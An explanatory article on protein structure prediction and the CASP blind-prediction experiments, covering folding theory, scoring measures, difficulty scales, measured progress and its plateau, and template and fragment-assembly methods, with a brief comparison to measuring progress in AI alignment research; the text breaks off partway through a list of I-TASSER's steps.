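# Protein structure prediction and the CASP competitions: how measured progress was made, and whether AI alignment research has anything comparable

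## What is protein structure prediction, and how does CASP test it?

Protein structure prediction means computing a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, the order of its chemical building blocks. Every two years since 1994, CASP (the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested how well computers can do this. The organisers release the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured, or will soon measure, but have not made public. Participants submit predicted shapes, and independent scientists compare them with the measured ones. The prediction season for CASP17 closed on 11 September 2026, and the organisers plan to post the results the day before the conference opens on 30 November (CASP, 2026).

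### Proteins and their shapes

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. Living cells use twenty common kinds. Biochemists call each amino acid in the chain a residue, and the order of the residues is the protein's sequence. Genes encode this order, so researchers can obtain it cheaply by sequencing DNA. Every residue contributes the same few atoms to a repeating backbone. Residues differ in their side chains, which are groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone.

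Inside a cell, the chain folds. Short stretches coil into helices or lie side by side as sheets (the secondary structure), and these pack together into the full, or tertiary, structure. The fold is the overall path of the backbone through space, without the fine detail. Long chains often form several compact parts, called domains, that hold their shape more or less independently. A modeller can get two domains right but set them at the wrong angle to each other, which is one reason CASP often scores domains separately.

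A protein's shape governs what it can do. An enzyme speeds up a reaction by holding other molecules in a pocket of the right shape, and most drugs are small molecules that fit into such pockets. In his Nobel lecture, *Studies on the Principles that Govern the Folding of Protein Chains*, Anfinsen (1972) observed that evolution can change much of a protein's sequence without loss of function, as long as the molecule and its active site keep their geometry.

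### Why the shape is computable in principle and hard in practice

The best-known evidence that sequence determines shape comes from Anfinsen's work on ribonuclease, a cow enzyme of 124 residues. Four bonds between sulphur atoms brace its folded chain. They link eight residues, which can pair off in 105 different ways (7 × 5 × 3). Anfinsen's group broke the bonds, unfolded the chain in concentrated urea, and let the bonds re-form while the urea was still there. This produced a mixture of pairings with about 1 per cent of the enzyme's normal activity, roughly what chance would give if only one pairing in 105 works. The group then removed the urea and added a little of a chemical that lets the bonds swap partners. Over several hours, the mixture turned into ordinary ribonuclease. Nothing in the test tube supplied a pattern to copy, so the information that determined the shape had to be in the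 sequence.

Anfinsen generalised this into what he called the thermodynamic hypothesis. He proposed that, in its normal surroundings, a protein takes the shape in which the whole system, including water and salts, has the lowest free energy. The surroundings matter because some proteins change shape when they bind a partner. Others have stretches with no fixed shape at all. Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021), in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, accept Anfinsen's finding "with important exceptions".

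A protein has too many possible shapes for anyone to predict its structure by calculating the free energy of each one and picking the lowest. Levinthal (1969) explained the problem in *How to Fold Graciously*, a talk that survives in a listener's notes. He took a protein of 150 amino acids and counted 450 ways its parts can turn, 300 of them rotations along the chain. Even a coarse division of those angles leaves about 10³⁰⁰ configurations (ten settings for each of the 300 rotations would give that number). Real proteins fold in seconds, which by his estimate is long enough to try at most about 10⁸ shapes. Anfinsen made a similar count for a 149-residue protein, allowing each residue only four to nine arrangements, and got between 4¹⁴⁹ and 9¹⁴⁹, or roughly 10⁹⁰ to 10¹⁴².

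The count rules out little beyond a blind search. Levinthal thought that a few local contacts form quickly and guide the rest of the folding. Unlike Anfinsen, he doubted that the final state must be the one with the lowest energy. *Levinthal's paradox* (Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi, 1992) later showed with a simple mathematical model that a small energy penalty for locally wrong arrangements, a few times the energy of ordinary thermal motion, shortens the search to a biologically reasonable time.

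John Moult, a biologist at the University of Maryland and co-founder of CASP, described two further obstacles to predicting structure by computer in an interview with student journalists for *A Deep Dive into Modeling and Mechanisms* (Hsu, Jang and Krishnapura, 2021). First, as the chain becomes compact, its parts block each other because they cannot pass through one another. Second, the difference in free energy between the folded and unfolded states is small compared with the individual forces between groups of atoms. A program that gets each force slightly wrong can therefore miss the correct structure entirely, even if it searches well.

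"The protein folding problem" has long meant both predicting the chain's final shape and explaining how the chain reaches it. The review *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era* follows the biophysicist Ken Dill and his co-workers in separating three problems: which physical forces favour the final shape, how the chain reaches it so fast, and how to compute the shape from the sequence. CASP's main contest tests the third. A program can do very well at it without explaining how the chain folds, and *Decoding an Amino Acid Sequence to Extract Information on Protein Folding* takes the view that prediction may be solved while the folding process remains unexplained.

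### Measured structures, templates and alignments

The correct answers in CASP's blind test come from laboratory measurements. RCSB PDB's *Methods for Determining Structure* lists three main techniques. In X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, pass X-rays through it and work out the positions of the atoms from the pattern of scattered X-rays. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy uses a strong magnetic field to find out which atoms are near each other, usually with the protein in solution. In cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), researchers freeze many copies of a molecule, photograph them with an electron beam and combine the pictures. Each technique has its own errors, so CASP's answer key is very good but not perfect.

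Researchers deposit the structures they publish in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a central public archive that dates from 1971 (wwPDB, *2026 News*, 2026). On 1 April 2026 it held 251,806 entries, about four-fifths of them from crystallography (RCSB PDB, 2026). Measuring a structure is slow and laborious and can fail after years of work, whereas sequences are abundant. In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) give this gap as the practical reason for wanting to compute structures from sequences.

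Predictors can also use the archive for template-based modelling, in which they start from a template, the PDB structure of a related protein, and adjust it. This works because related proteins keep largely the same fold even after their sequences have drifted so far apart that the relationship is hard to see. Free modelling, formerly called "ab initio" (Latin for "from the beginning"), is prediction for a protein with no detectable template.

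Both approaches rely on the multiple sequence alignment, a table in which each row is the sequence of one related protein and each column holds the residues that correspond to one another. If a column hardly varies across a family, most substitutions at that position do damage, and Anfinsen had already noted that this is true of residues in a protein's tightly packed interior. The modeller also uses the alignment to decide where residues of the new protein belong on the template. If the alignment slips by one position, every residue after the slip is misplaced until a gap corrects the error.

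The difference between the two kinds of modelling is one of degree. For CASP14, in 2020, the organisers sorted the structures to be predicted into four classes: easy template cases, hard template cases, cases with only remote structural relatives, and free modelling. A protein's class depends on which structures are in the archive and how well search programs can find them, so a free-modelling case from 1994 might be a template case now.

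### How CASP began

In the early 1990s, progress in the field appeared to be fast. Modellers were using simplified physical descriptions of the protein chain and a new technique, threading, in which a program scores how well a sequence fits each fold in a library of known folds. Lupas and his co-authors, who were assessors in CASP14, recall that the reported advances did not carry over into practical use. They write that some of the successes may have been "postdiction", the prediction of structures that the predictors already knew.

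This need not involve dishonesty. A modeller makes many choices, such as which template to use, how to weight the forces, and which of a hundred candidate models to show. A modeller who already knows the right structure can favour it in those choices without intending to. Moult told Hsu and colleagues that modellers have too much leeway with a virtual protein, and that CASP was a simple way to restore the rigour of experiment.

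The founders' own paper, *A Large-Scale Experiment to Assess Protein Structure Prediction Methods* (Moult, Pedersen and colleagues, 1995), is more diplomatic and doesn't accuse anyone of postdiction. The founders wrote that methods had "apparently been advancing rapidly" and that they wanted to know what those methods could deliver. They thought the only objective way to find out was to have people predict structures without any knowledge of the answers. The textbook chapter *CASP and Other Community-Wide Assessments to Advance the Field of Structure Prediction* also mentions outside pressure from users who had grown uneasy about over-optimistic claims.

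The organisers struggled to find targets for the first round, which they sought through personal contacts, mass emails and appeals at meetings. They gathered information on 33 proteins but received predictions for only 24, because some laboratories did not finish their structures in time and others published theirs without enough warning. Thirty-five teams took part between March and October 1994. They submitted 34 models by what was then called comparative modelling, on seven targets with clear relatives of known structure. They also submitted 66 predictions by threading and 29 by ab initio methods, both on about 20 targets. Three teams of assessors, one for each category, had a month to judge the predictions before a meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California that December.

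The results were poor. In comparative modelling, the template supplied a roughly correct fold, but modellers struggled to get closer to the target than the template already was. They misaligned sequences and misplaced the loops that had no counterpart in the template. About a third of the models the assessors checked had residues with the wrong handedness, mirror-image forms that do not belong in natural proteins. According to the textbook chapter, the energy calculations meant to refine the models may have caused these errors. Threading often identified the right fold but aligned the sequence to it incorrectly. Lupas and colleagues call the ab initio results for targets without templates "essentially random", though the textbook chapter credits the methods with some recognisable motifs and rough models of very small proteins.

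"Plenty went wrong with these predictions", Moult and colleagues wrote. They considered these failures the main value of the exercise, because they gave a fairly precise picture of where each method failed. They also acknowledged the exercise's limits. Predictors did not know how seriously others would take the outcome, so some had put in far more effort than others. A few had submitted only one prediction, too few to judge a method by. The criteria had changed along the way. Nearly everyone took part in the first two categories, but of four people the organisers considered key to ab initio prediction, two refused to take part and two never submitted anything. The organisers asked readers not to use the results to praise or condemn any particular group.

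### One round from start to finish

CASP still uses this basic design, on a much larger scale. Each round begins with a request to crystallographers, NMR spectroscopists and cryo-EM laboratories for structures that they expect to make public within a few months. The call for targets in CASP (2020) describes the experiment as "completely dependent" on their generosity. The targets are therefore whatever laboratories happen to be finishing that year, not a random sample of proteins. The laboratories agree to hold their structures back, and often there is no finished structure to leak when they propose a target. In slides on the 2024 round, Kryshtafovych, one of the organisers, reports that laboratories usually supply 40 to 50 per cent of the structures when they propose the targets, but supplied only about 20 per cent in 2024.

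From about May to July the organisers release the sequences, and anyone may take part. Automatic servers, which are programs that must answer without human help, have 72 hours to return a model. Other groups typically have three weeks and may use any expertise and any public data, including the servers' models once CASP has posted them. The two deadlines help show how much experts can add to what programs do alone. Timetables vary with the task. In 2024 groups had two weeks to model a target before the organisers disclosed how many copies of each chain it contained, then two more weeks to model it again using that information.

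The organisers sometimes have to drop targets that are no longer secret. In 2024 they cancelled two because preprints about them were already public, and three others because they never received a structure.

As the measured structures come in, the organisers divide them into evaluation units, which CASP scores individually. Many units are single domains, but neighbouring domains may stay together if predictors modelled them as well together as separately. Assessors then compare the predicted models with the measured structures. For single proteins, they mainly use GDT_TS, a score from 0 to 100 for how much of the backbone lies close to its measured position, but they may add their own measures. They see group numbers instead of names, so the test is double-blind. They may not compete in the parts they judge, and participants may not contact them directly.

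At the end, CASP publishes the models, the numerical results, and short descriptions of the methods. Groups that don't send a description can't give a talk at the closing conference. The assessors' papers appear afterwards in a special issue of a journal, usually *Proteins*.

In CASP14, 97 research groups from 19 countries tested 215 methods and submitted more than 67,000 predictions across six categories (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*). The 1994 experiment produced 129 predictions. For CASP14, laboratories supplied 52 structures of proteins and complexes in time, which the organisers turned into 68 targets for single-chain modelling and then into 96 evaluation units.

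### Alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. Researchers are producing more papers, methods and tests, and people ask whether this is progress, partly because the literature on protein modelling was also growing before 1994. A modeller then could point to structures that a method had reproduced. An alignment researcher can point to a model that behaves well on a test, but may also have designed the test, and it is often unclear what the equivalent of the measured structure would be, an answer that exists independently and that no participant has seen.

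## How are predictions scored, and how can one round be compared with another?

A predicted structure and a measured one are both lists of atom positions, and it is not obvious how an assessor should reduce the hundreds of differences between them to one number. CASP's main scores use one atom per residue, the alpha carbon, which is the backbone atom that carries the side chain. The assessor lays the predicted structure over the measured one as closely as possible (a superposition) and then measures how far each predicted atom is from its measured place. The distances are in ångströms, or ten-billionths of a metre. Neighbouring alpha carbons in a chain are about 3.8 ångströms apart.

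### RMSD and GDT_TS

The traditional measure is the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), which is the square root of the average squared error across residues. Squaring lets a few large errors dominate the result. In a model of 100 residues, for example, 90 might be off by 1 ångström and the other 10, perhaps a loose tail at the end of the chain, by 30. The average of the squares is (90 × 1² + 10 × 30²)/100 = 90.9, so the RMSD is about 9.5 ångströms. A useless model with every residue 9.5 ångströms out of place would get the same RMSD as this one, which is right for 90 per cent of the residues.

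CASP's standard score, GDT_TS (global distance test, total score), is a count of well-placed residues. P1 is the percentage of residues within 1 ångström of their measured positions, and P2, P4 and P8 are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. The score is their average:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

If 40 per cent of residues are within 1 ångström, 60 per cent within 2, 80 per cent within 4 and 90 per cent within 8, the score is 67.5. The model with the loose tail scores 90 whether the tail is 10 ångströms out of place or 30.

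*Assessment of Progress Over the CASP Experiments* (Venclovas, Zemla and colleagues, 2003) describes the search used to find the four percentages. The program takes a short piece of the model's backbone, three, five or seven residues long, and superposes it on the same piece of the measured structure. It adds all other residues that now fall within the cutoff, superposes again, and repeats until the set stops changing. After trying all the pieces, it keeps the largest set for each cutoff, so the four percentages can come from four different superpositions. The search is approximate, and *A polynomial time algorithm for computing the area under a GDT curve* reports that its result differs from the true GDT_TS in about 10 per cent of cases.

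With four cutoffs, one score can cover models of very different quality. Nearly every residue in a good model is within 8 ångströms, so the 1 and 2 ångström cutoffs distinguish good models from excellent ones. The looser cutoffs distinguish between rough models, where few residues pass the tight ones. If a modeller's alignment slips by one residue, the backbone there is 3.8 ångströms out, just within the 4 ångström cutoff. A slip of four residues puts it about 10 ångströms out, beyond all four cutoffs.

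Kryshtafovych and colleagues write in their overview of CASP14 that the fold is usually correct when the score is above 50. A score of 80 corresponds to an RMSD of about 2.5 ångströms, and a score of 90 to about 1.5. They based these two conversions on CASP14 models, nearly all of which were close enough to the measured structures for RMSD to be informative.

GDT_TS works less well for very accurate and very rough models. Two models with every residue within 1 ångström both score 100, even if one is much closer than the other. CASP7, in 2006, therefore introduced a stricter version, GDT_HA ("high accuracy"), with cutoffs of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. Among very rough models, assessors who inspected the structures have sometimes judged a model other than the top-scoring one to be the best. In one CASP6 case, the top-scoring model had a strand lying over every strand of the measured sheet,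 but its strands were connected in the wrong order.

### TM-score and lDDT

A fixed cutoff is harder to meet across a large structure than a small one, so the TM-score (template modelling score) adjusts for protein length. Each residue contributes 1/(1 + (d/d₀)²), where d is its error in ångströms, and the score is the sum of the contributions divided by the protein's length. The value of d₀ grows with the number of residues L, as 1.24 × ∛(L − 15) − 1.8, and is about 3.7 ångströms for a protein of 100 residues and 6.4 for one of 300. A residue with an error of 3.7 ångströms therefore contributes half of its maximum in the shorter protein and three-quarters in the longer one. Scores run from 0 to 1, and *Balancing speed and precision in protein folding* gives 0.5 as the level above which two structures share a fold.

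GDT_TS and the TM-score both depend on superimposing the model on the experimental structure, which is a problem when a protein has parts that move relative to each other. If a modeller builds two equal-sized domains perfectly but sets them at the wrong angle, no superposition fits both, so the whole chain gets a GDT_TS of only about 50.

The lDDT (local distance difference test), which dates from CASP9 in 2010, does not require superimposing the model on the measured structure. *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* explains that it uses pairs of atoms that lie within 15 ångströms of each other in the measured structure. For each pair, the program checks whether the distance in the model agrees to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. The score is the share of distances that agree, averaged over the four thresholds, on a scale from 0 to 100. A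 wrong angle between two domains affects only the pairs that span them. The test can also include side-chain atoms, which GDT_TS does not use.

### Evaluation units and rankings

The two perfectly built domains would each get a GDT_TS of 100 if they were scored as separate evaluation units. But assessors have to decide where to divide the protein, and they do so using its measured structure, which the predictors did not have. *Evaluation of template‐based modeling in CASP13* points out that domains stay together when predictors place them well, so the units can become larger and harder as predictors improve, which hides part of the improvement.

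To rank groups, assessors combine results over units of very different difficulty. A GDT_TS of 70 may be outstanding on one unit and ordinary on another, so they convert each score to a z-score, which is the score minus the average for that unit, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores are spread). *Model Quality Assessment for CASP16* describes the traditional procedure. Assessors compute the average and standard deviation from all the models, remove entries more than two (sometimes three) standard deviations below the average, and compute both again. They then raise negative z-scores to zero and usually give missing predictions zero as well. A group's total is the sum over all units. A disastrous model therefore scores the same as a slightly below-average one, so groups can take risks.

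A z-score can't show progress between rounds, because it only compares a group with the other groups in the same round. If a group scores 70 on a unit where the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 10, its z-score is 2. If every group scores 20 points higher in the next round, its z-score is still 2. A record total z-score may mean that the winner was exceptionally good or that the other groups were weak.

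Rankings also depend on the score used. In CASP12 the assessors of template-based models combined GDT_HA with a measure of how well each group had estimated its own errors. *An analysis and evaluation of the WeFold collaborative for protein structure prediction*, about a project in which several laboratories pooled parts of their methods, shows that ranking by GDT_TS alone gives a different list of leading groups.

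### A scale of difficulty

The Protein Structure Prediction Center, which runs CASP's infrastructure, says that the backbones of template-based models improved more between 2014 and 2016 than in the previous ten years. This comparison involves models of different proteins, because every round has new targets. The average GDT_TS would rise in a year of easy targets even if no method had changed.

Four of CASP's regular analysts, Andriy Kryshtafovych, Česlovas Venclovas, Krzysztof Fidelis and John Moult, dealt with this by estimating how hard each target was. Once the measured structure is available, they compare it with every structure that was in the PDB before the prediction deadline and take the most similar as the best template. They then record coverage, the percentage of the target that lies within 5 ångströms of the template when the two are superposed, and sequence identity, the percentage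 of overlapping residues that are the same in both proteins. If several templates cover the target almost equally well, they choose one whose sequence is clearly closer.

Templates with lower sequence identity to the target also tend to cover less of it. Kryshtafovych, Venclovas and colleagues (2005), in *Progress Over the First Decade of CASP Experiments*, found that templates with more than 30 per cent identity covered 80 to 100 per cent of the target. Between 20 and 30 per cent identity, coverage was sometimes as low as 55 per cent, and below 20 per cent identity it could drop under half.

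To get a single scale, they rank the targets by coverage and again by sequence identity, and average the two ranks:

relative difficulty = (rank by coverage + rank by sequence identity) / 2

A target that ranks 100th on one list and 140th on the other has a difficulty of 120. The 2005 paper also compares 15 other definitions by how closely each tracked the quality of the best models, and none did better than the original. Later assessors replaced the ranks with a weighted sum.

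The scale is based on the best template that existed, even if nobody could have found it. A protein can count as well covered when its only structural relative has an unrecognisable sequence, though predictors in that round might have had no way of knowing that the template existed. Including sequence identity in the average only roughly corrects for this.

### The first decade, measured

The 2005 paper compares CASP6, held in 2004, with the five rounds before it. For each target, the authors took the model with the highest GDT_TS from any group. They ordered the targets by difficulty, averaged the scores over each set of five neighbouring targets, and fitted a smooth curve, which they call a trend line, to each round's points. If one round's trend line lies above another's, that round's best models were better on targets of similar difficulty.

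They repeated the exercise with the average of the six best models from different groups, to see whether the whole field was improving or only its leaders. Venclovas and colleagues had explained in 2003 that they did not average over everyone because many participants were not professional computational biologists or were trying out ideas they did not expect to win.

Scores improved most for targets of middling difficulty, where the best rose from about 30 in CASP1 to about 60 in CASP6. For the easiest targets, those with at least half their residues identical to a template's, scores started above 90 and hardly changed. For the hardest targets, proteins with new folds or only chance resemblances to known ones, results barely differed between CASP5 and CASP6. In CASP6, 17 of 25 best models had more than 40 residues within 4 ångströms, compared with 15 of 23 in CASP5. The authors thought several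 of the new models looked much better than this measure indicated, and concluded that they still lacked an adequate score for rough models.

They proposed considering the task complete when almost all models scored above 90, whatever the difficulty. They wrote that another decade of progress at the same rate "would result in excellent models".

The paper acknowledges that the scale leaves out how many related sequences and additional templates a predictor could use, so part of the rise may come from growing databases. It also calls domain boundaries "nearly always subjective", and splits a template-based target only if a predictor could probably have seen the division and the parts posed different modelling problems.

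The paper also reports that each round's trend line lies above the one before. Two years earlier, Venclovas and colleagues had plotted the best models on the same kind of scale and found CASP2, CASP3 and CASP4 hard to tell apart. The later paper added fitted curves, whereas the earlier one mentions only averaging over five targets. The doubling since CASP1 is far too large to be an effect of curve fitting, but the fitting may partly explain why each round's line lies above the last. The later paper's text gives no margin of error for the curves.

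### How far the comparison can be trusted

The number of targets limits what any such curve can show, especially for hard targets. The 2003 paper had only 16 new-fold targets from CASP4 and 15 from CASP5, and it warned that so small a sample could be hiding an advance. Suppose scores on hard targets have a standard deviation of 20 points. The difference in average score between two rounds of 15 targets then has a standard error of about 7 points, so a rise of less than about 15 points could easily be luck. Larger rounds help less than their target counts suggest, because domains from the same protein are not independent tests.

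One way to reduce the effect of the noise is to compare rounds further apart, since change over a decade is easier to see than change over two years. *CASP10 results compared to those of previous CASP experiments* (Kryshtafovych, Fidelis and Moult, 2013) takes this approach, comparing CASP10 mainly with CASP5.

The mix of targets also changes in ways that the difficulty scale doesn't capture. Since CASP11 the structures have tended to be larger, and some come from big assemblies in which a protein's neighbours affect its shape. The organisers also influence the mix. In CASP10 they reserved some targets for servers and chose the targets for all groups from the harder ones, according to Kryshtafovych, Monastyrskyy and Fidelis (2013). Bouatta and colleagues note that a new PDB structure picked at random is, on average, easier to predict than most CASP targets. CASP scores are therefore a poor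 guide to how well a method predicts a typical protein, and probably understate it.

More recent assessors have compared rounds by using a computer program as a baseline. ColabFold, a public tool that runs AlphaFold 2, the system DeepMind entered in CASP14, took part in both CASP15 and CASP16. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* reports that the best group's average GDT_HA rose from 71.6 to 77.4 between those rounds, while ColabFold's rose from 64.7 to 72.2. Because ColabFold's score also rose, the assessors inferred that the targets had probably become easier. The best group's lead over ColabFold shrank from 6.9 points to 5.2. The baseline was not perfectly fixed, because ColabFold had newer databases and a newer version of AlphaFold 2 in CASP16. For protein complexes, *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* also selects CASP15 targets whose spread of difficulty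 matches that of CASP16.

Taking the best model from all groups introduces its own bias, because the best of many entries tends to beat the best of a few. Thirty-five teams took part in 1994 and more than 200 groups in 2004. If every group's score were drawn at random from the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 200 would beat the best of 35 by about 6 points on average, even if methods hadn't improved. The true effect is probably smaller, since many teams start from the same servers' models and so make similar predictions. This bias can't account for a rise from 30 to 60, but that rise averages only 6 points a round over five intervals, so a bias of a few points matters when comparing neighbouring rounds.

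The best-of-all line also shows better results than any one predictor achieved, because it uses the best model for each target, which can be identified only once the correct structure is known. The 2005 paper reports that, for small proteins, modellers said they often generated an accurate model but couldn't tell it from the less accurate ones. The paper also tests whether individual groups were consistently good by comparing the results with a lottery that picked six winners at random for each hard target, with more tickets for groups that had submitted more models. A group could reach the top six on two or three targets by chance, but one group in CASP6 did so on 13 of 25, far more often than chance would explain.

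The scoring criteria also change from round to round. The CASP10 assessors of template-based models combined GDT_HA with three other measures, the CASP12 assessors used the formula with self-estimated errors, and the CASP16 assessors ranked single proteins on nine scores. CASP keeps the submitted models, so analysts can apply one score to all of them, and the trend lines use GDT_TS even for CASP1. Target categories are harder to hold constant. Venclovas and colleagues counted 15 targets in CASP5's hardest group, but the 2005 paper lists 23 for the same round because it uses a different boundary for the group.

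Near the top of the scale, errors in the measured structures begin to affect scores. In X-ray structures, the positions in a protein's core are typically off by a few tenths of an ångström, and packing into a crystal can bend loops that would lie differently in solution. The trend lines of the earlier rounds reached about 90 for the easiest targets, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues took that as roughly the highest score to expect. Daniel Rigden, an assessor in CASP14, examined 105 residues where very good models disagreed with the crystal structure and found that 64 were close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal, which the predictors knew nothing about.

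These errors are also hard to separate from target difficulty. In CASP14, 90 per cent of the easiest targets had high-resolution X-ray structures, while most of the hardest had low-resolution X-ray, cryo-EM or NMR structures. A lower score on a hard target could therefore result from a worse model or a less accurate experimental structure. For one NMR target, the best models fitted the laboratory's raw data better than the laboratory's structure did.

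A flat trend is equally ambiguous at this level. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues find that the share of single-protein units with an RMSD below 1 ångström has not increased over the last three rounds. They consider this consistent with models having reached the limit of experimental accuracy, but the share would also stay flat if methods had stalled.

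## Why did accuracy rise in the 1990s and then level off?

Scores rose in CASP's first decade mainly because modellers got better at finding a protein's distant relatives in the PDB and at aligning the sequences. For small proteins with no template, they also learned to build models from short pieces of known structures. Progress then slowed sharply. According to the Protein Structure Prediction Center, gains in template-based modelling did not match those of the first ten years until CASP12, in 2016.

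### The scores from CASP1 to CASP10

Between CASP1 and CASP6, the best scores for targets of medium difficulty doubled to about 60, while scores for the easiest targets had little room to rise. The largest gain came between CASP1 and CASP2. In *Comparison of Performance in Successive CASP Experiments*, Venclovas, Zemla and colleagues (2001) counted how many residues the best models had aligned correctly. They found a clear improvement between those two rounds, no change between CASP2 and CASP3, and a barely detectable improvement between CASP3 and CASP4. Later papers in the series reported modest gains for targets of medium difficulty in CASP5 and again in CASP6.

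For hard targets, the analysts also used the simpler test of whether the best model had more than 40 residues within 4 ångströms of their measured positions.

| Round | Hard targets that passed |
|---|---|
| CASP1 (1994) | 0 |
| CASP2 (1996) | 1 |
| CASP3 (1998) | 5 of 11 |
| CASP4 (2000) | 10 of 16 |
| CASP5 (2002) | 15 of 23 |
| CASP6 (2004) | 17 of 25 |

The share of hard targets that passed rose from 45 per cent in CASP3 to 63 per cent in CASP4, then only to 65 and 68 per cent in the next two rounds. The rounds define a hard target slightly differently, so small differences mean little. The evidence for the rise in CASP4 is also weaker than the percentages suggest. Three of the seven shortest hard targets passed in CASP4, the same as in CASP3. The number of groups attempting hard targets had also nearly doubled, from 63 to 124, which made it more likely that a target would pass by luck.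 In CASP4, 26 groups reached the top six on exactly one target. When Venclovas and colleagues averaged the models of the six best groups instead of taking the single best, only 4 of the 10 successful targets still passed.

Later assessments found little or no measurable progress. *Assessment of CASP7 structure predictions for template free targets* (2007) reported "a sense of progress" in free modelling that the assessors could not demonstrate objectively. In *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, their introduction to the results of CASP8 (2008), the organisers Moult, Fidelis and colleagues reported "no detectable progress" on the established measures, with or without templates. Kryshtafovych and colleagues compared CASP10 with CASP5 and wrote that overall backbone accuracy "appears little changed in the last decade".

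Popular accounts often date the plateau from CASP5, in 2002. The CASP10 comparison supports that date in hindsight, but people judging the rounds at the time would have chosen other dates. The count for hard targets flattens after CASP4. Venclovas and colleagues reported in 2003 that they saw no significant improvement in alignment since CASP2, except at very low sequence identity. Scores for targets of middling difficulty were still rising in CASP6. This gain is hard to reconcile with the finding that CASP10 was little better than CASP5. Either it was too small to distinguish from noise, or later targets were harder in ways the difficulty scale didn't measure.

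### Finding a template and copying it

To model a protein on a relative whose structure is known, a program searches the PDB for a similar sequence, the template, and aligns it with the target. It copies the template's backbone wherever the alignment pairs residues, builds loops where the template has no counterpart, adds the target's side chains, and adjusts the result to remove clashes. If more than about 30 per cent of the residues are identical, the alignment is usually easy. Even in the early rounds, most of the best models of such targets correctly aligned every residue that could be aligned.

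At lower sequence identity, a simple search may miss the relative. Threading was one solution. A program places the sequence on each fold in a library and scores how well every residue suits its position. Oily residues in the interior improve the score, for example, as do pairs of residues that often touch in known proteins. The fold with the best total becomes the template. Because the score depends on the fit between sequence and structure, threading can recognise a fold even when the two proteins' sequences look unrelated.

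Alignment remained the weak point, as it had been in CASP1. The best CASP4 models in this category used a correct template in all but two cases, yet they generally had no more than 40 per cent of their residues correctly aligned.

Profile searches improved both steps. A profile is a table that records how often each of the twenty amino acids occurs at each position in a protein family. If nearly every relative has glycine at one position, a candidate without it loses many points, while a mismatch at a variable position loses few. PSI-BLAST, published in 1997, builds its profile in rounds. It searches with one sequence, makes a profile from the relatives it finds, and searches again with the profile to find more distant ones. Later programs such as HHpred also build a profile for every template and compare it with the target's profile. HHpred ranked first among the servers on template-based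 targets in CASP9, and *Automatic Prediction of Protein 3D Structures by Probabilistic Multi-template Homology Modeling* reports that it ran at about 350 times the speed of the other leading groups.

Part of the gain came from data, because profiles get better as sequence databases grow. Venclovas and colleagues asked whether data or methods explained the gain and answered "a bit of both", because using the extra sequences had taken a great deal of new programming.

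A better alignment can only bring a model as close to the target as the template is. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that by CASP6 the best alignments of mid-range targets were typically within 20 per cent of the optimum, but up to 40 per cent of the structure had no counterpart in the best template. Further gains required taking the missing parts from other templates, building them from scratch, or moving the copied backbone towards its true position. The CASP5 analysis had found no sign that any of these improved on correctly copying the best template. In CASP6 a few models did contain correct features from second templates, but refining the copied parts still showed no sign of improving them. Template-based modelling was therefore approaching a limit that the available methods could do little to raise.

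### Building from fragments

Without a template, a program has to generate shapes and choose among them. The most successful approach of the period was fragment assembly, as in Rosetta, a program from David Baker's group at the University of Washington. Fragment assembly relies on the fact that a short stretch of sequence limits the local shapes the chain can take, but not to a single one.

Rosetta first divides the target sequence into overlapping windows of three or nine residues. For each window, it collects pieces of known structures that resemble the target's sequence and predicted local structure there. Then, starting from an extended chain, it picks a window at random and replaces the backbone angles there with those of one of the pieces, which moves everything beyond the window. The program then scores the whole shape, favouring compact chains, buried oily residues and well-paired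 strands, and penalising overlapping atoms.

If the score (an approximate energy, so lower is better) falls, Rosetta keeps the change. If it rises by an amount ΔE, Rosetta keeps the change with probability

exp(−ΔE/T)

where T sets how tolerant the search is. It accepts a rise equal to T about 37 per cent of the time and a rise of 3T about 5 per cent of the time. These occasional backward steps let the search escape from shapes that every single change would make worse. After many thousands of replacements the run ends with one candidate structure. The modeller repeats the run thousands of times and groups similar candidates together. A large group suggests a broad region of low energy, so its centre is a sensible guess.

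The Protein Structure Prediction Center thinks CASP4, in 2000, probably produced the first free model of reasonable accuracy. One model from that round, of target T0091, had an RMSD of 5 ångströms over all 90 residues of the protein. The fold was new and nobody knew the protein's function, so the modellers had to rely almost entirely on their methods. One group, almost certainly Baker's, had a model in the top six for 15 of the 16 hard targets. Venclovas and colleagues, who did not name the group, found this far beyond what chance would produce.

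The second landmark came at CASP6 in 2004, when Baker's group submitted a model of the small protein T0281 with an RMSD of 1.5 ångströms from the crystal structure. Baker Lab's *High-resolution Protein Prediction* describes it as the first blind ab initio prediction close to atomic resolution. The group had added a second stage, in which the program represents every atom, including those in the side chains, and makes small adjustments to improve how they pack together. The model reproduced some of the real protein's packing. The PDB already contained a protein with a similar fold, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues noted that the best model was substantially more accurate than a copy of that protein's structure would have been.

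### Combining other programs' models

By the early 2000s dozens of automatic servers were returning models for each target, and consensus methods used them. A meta-server, a program that collects other servers' results, compares all the models and selects the one that most resembles the rest. This works because models with the right fold are similar, while wrong models tend to be wrong in different ways. If four servers out of ten return roughly the same fold and the other six each return a different one, the method selects the shared fold even though most of the servers were wrong. It fails if many servers make the same mistake or only one finds the right fold.

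Venclovas and colleagues credited meta-servers with the main advance in CASP5, which was on targets of medium difficulty. Consensus makes it easier to find the best prediction that existing methods have produced, but the selected model still comes from one of those methods.

I-TASSER, from Yang Zhang's group, goes further and builds new models from the servers' findings:

1. Several threading programs search for templates.
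2. I-TASSER cuts out the pieces that align well. They can be much longer than Rosetta's.
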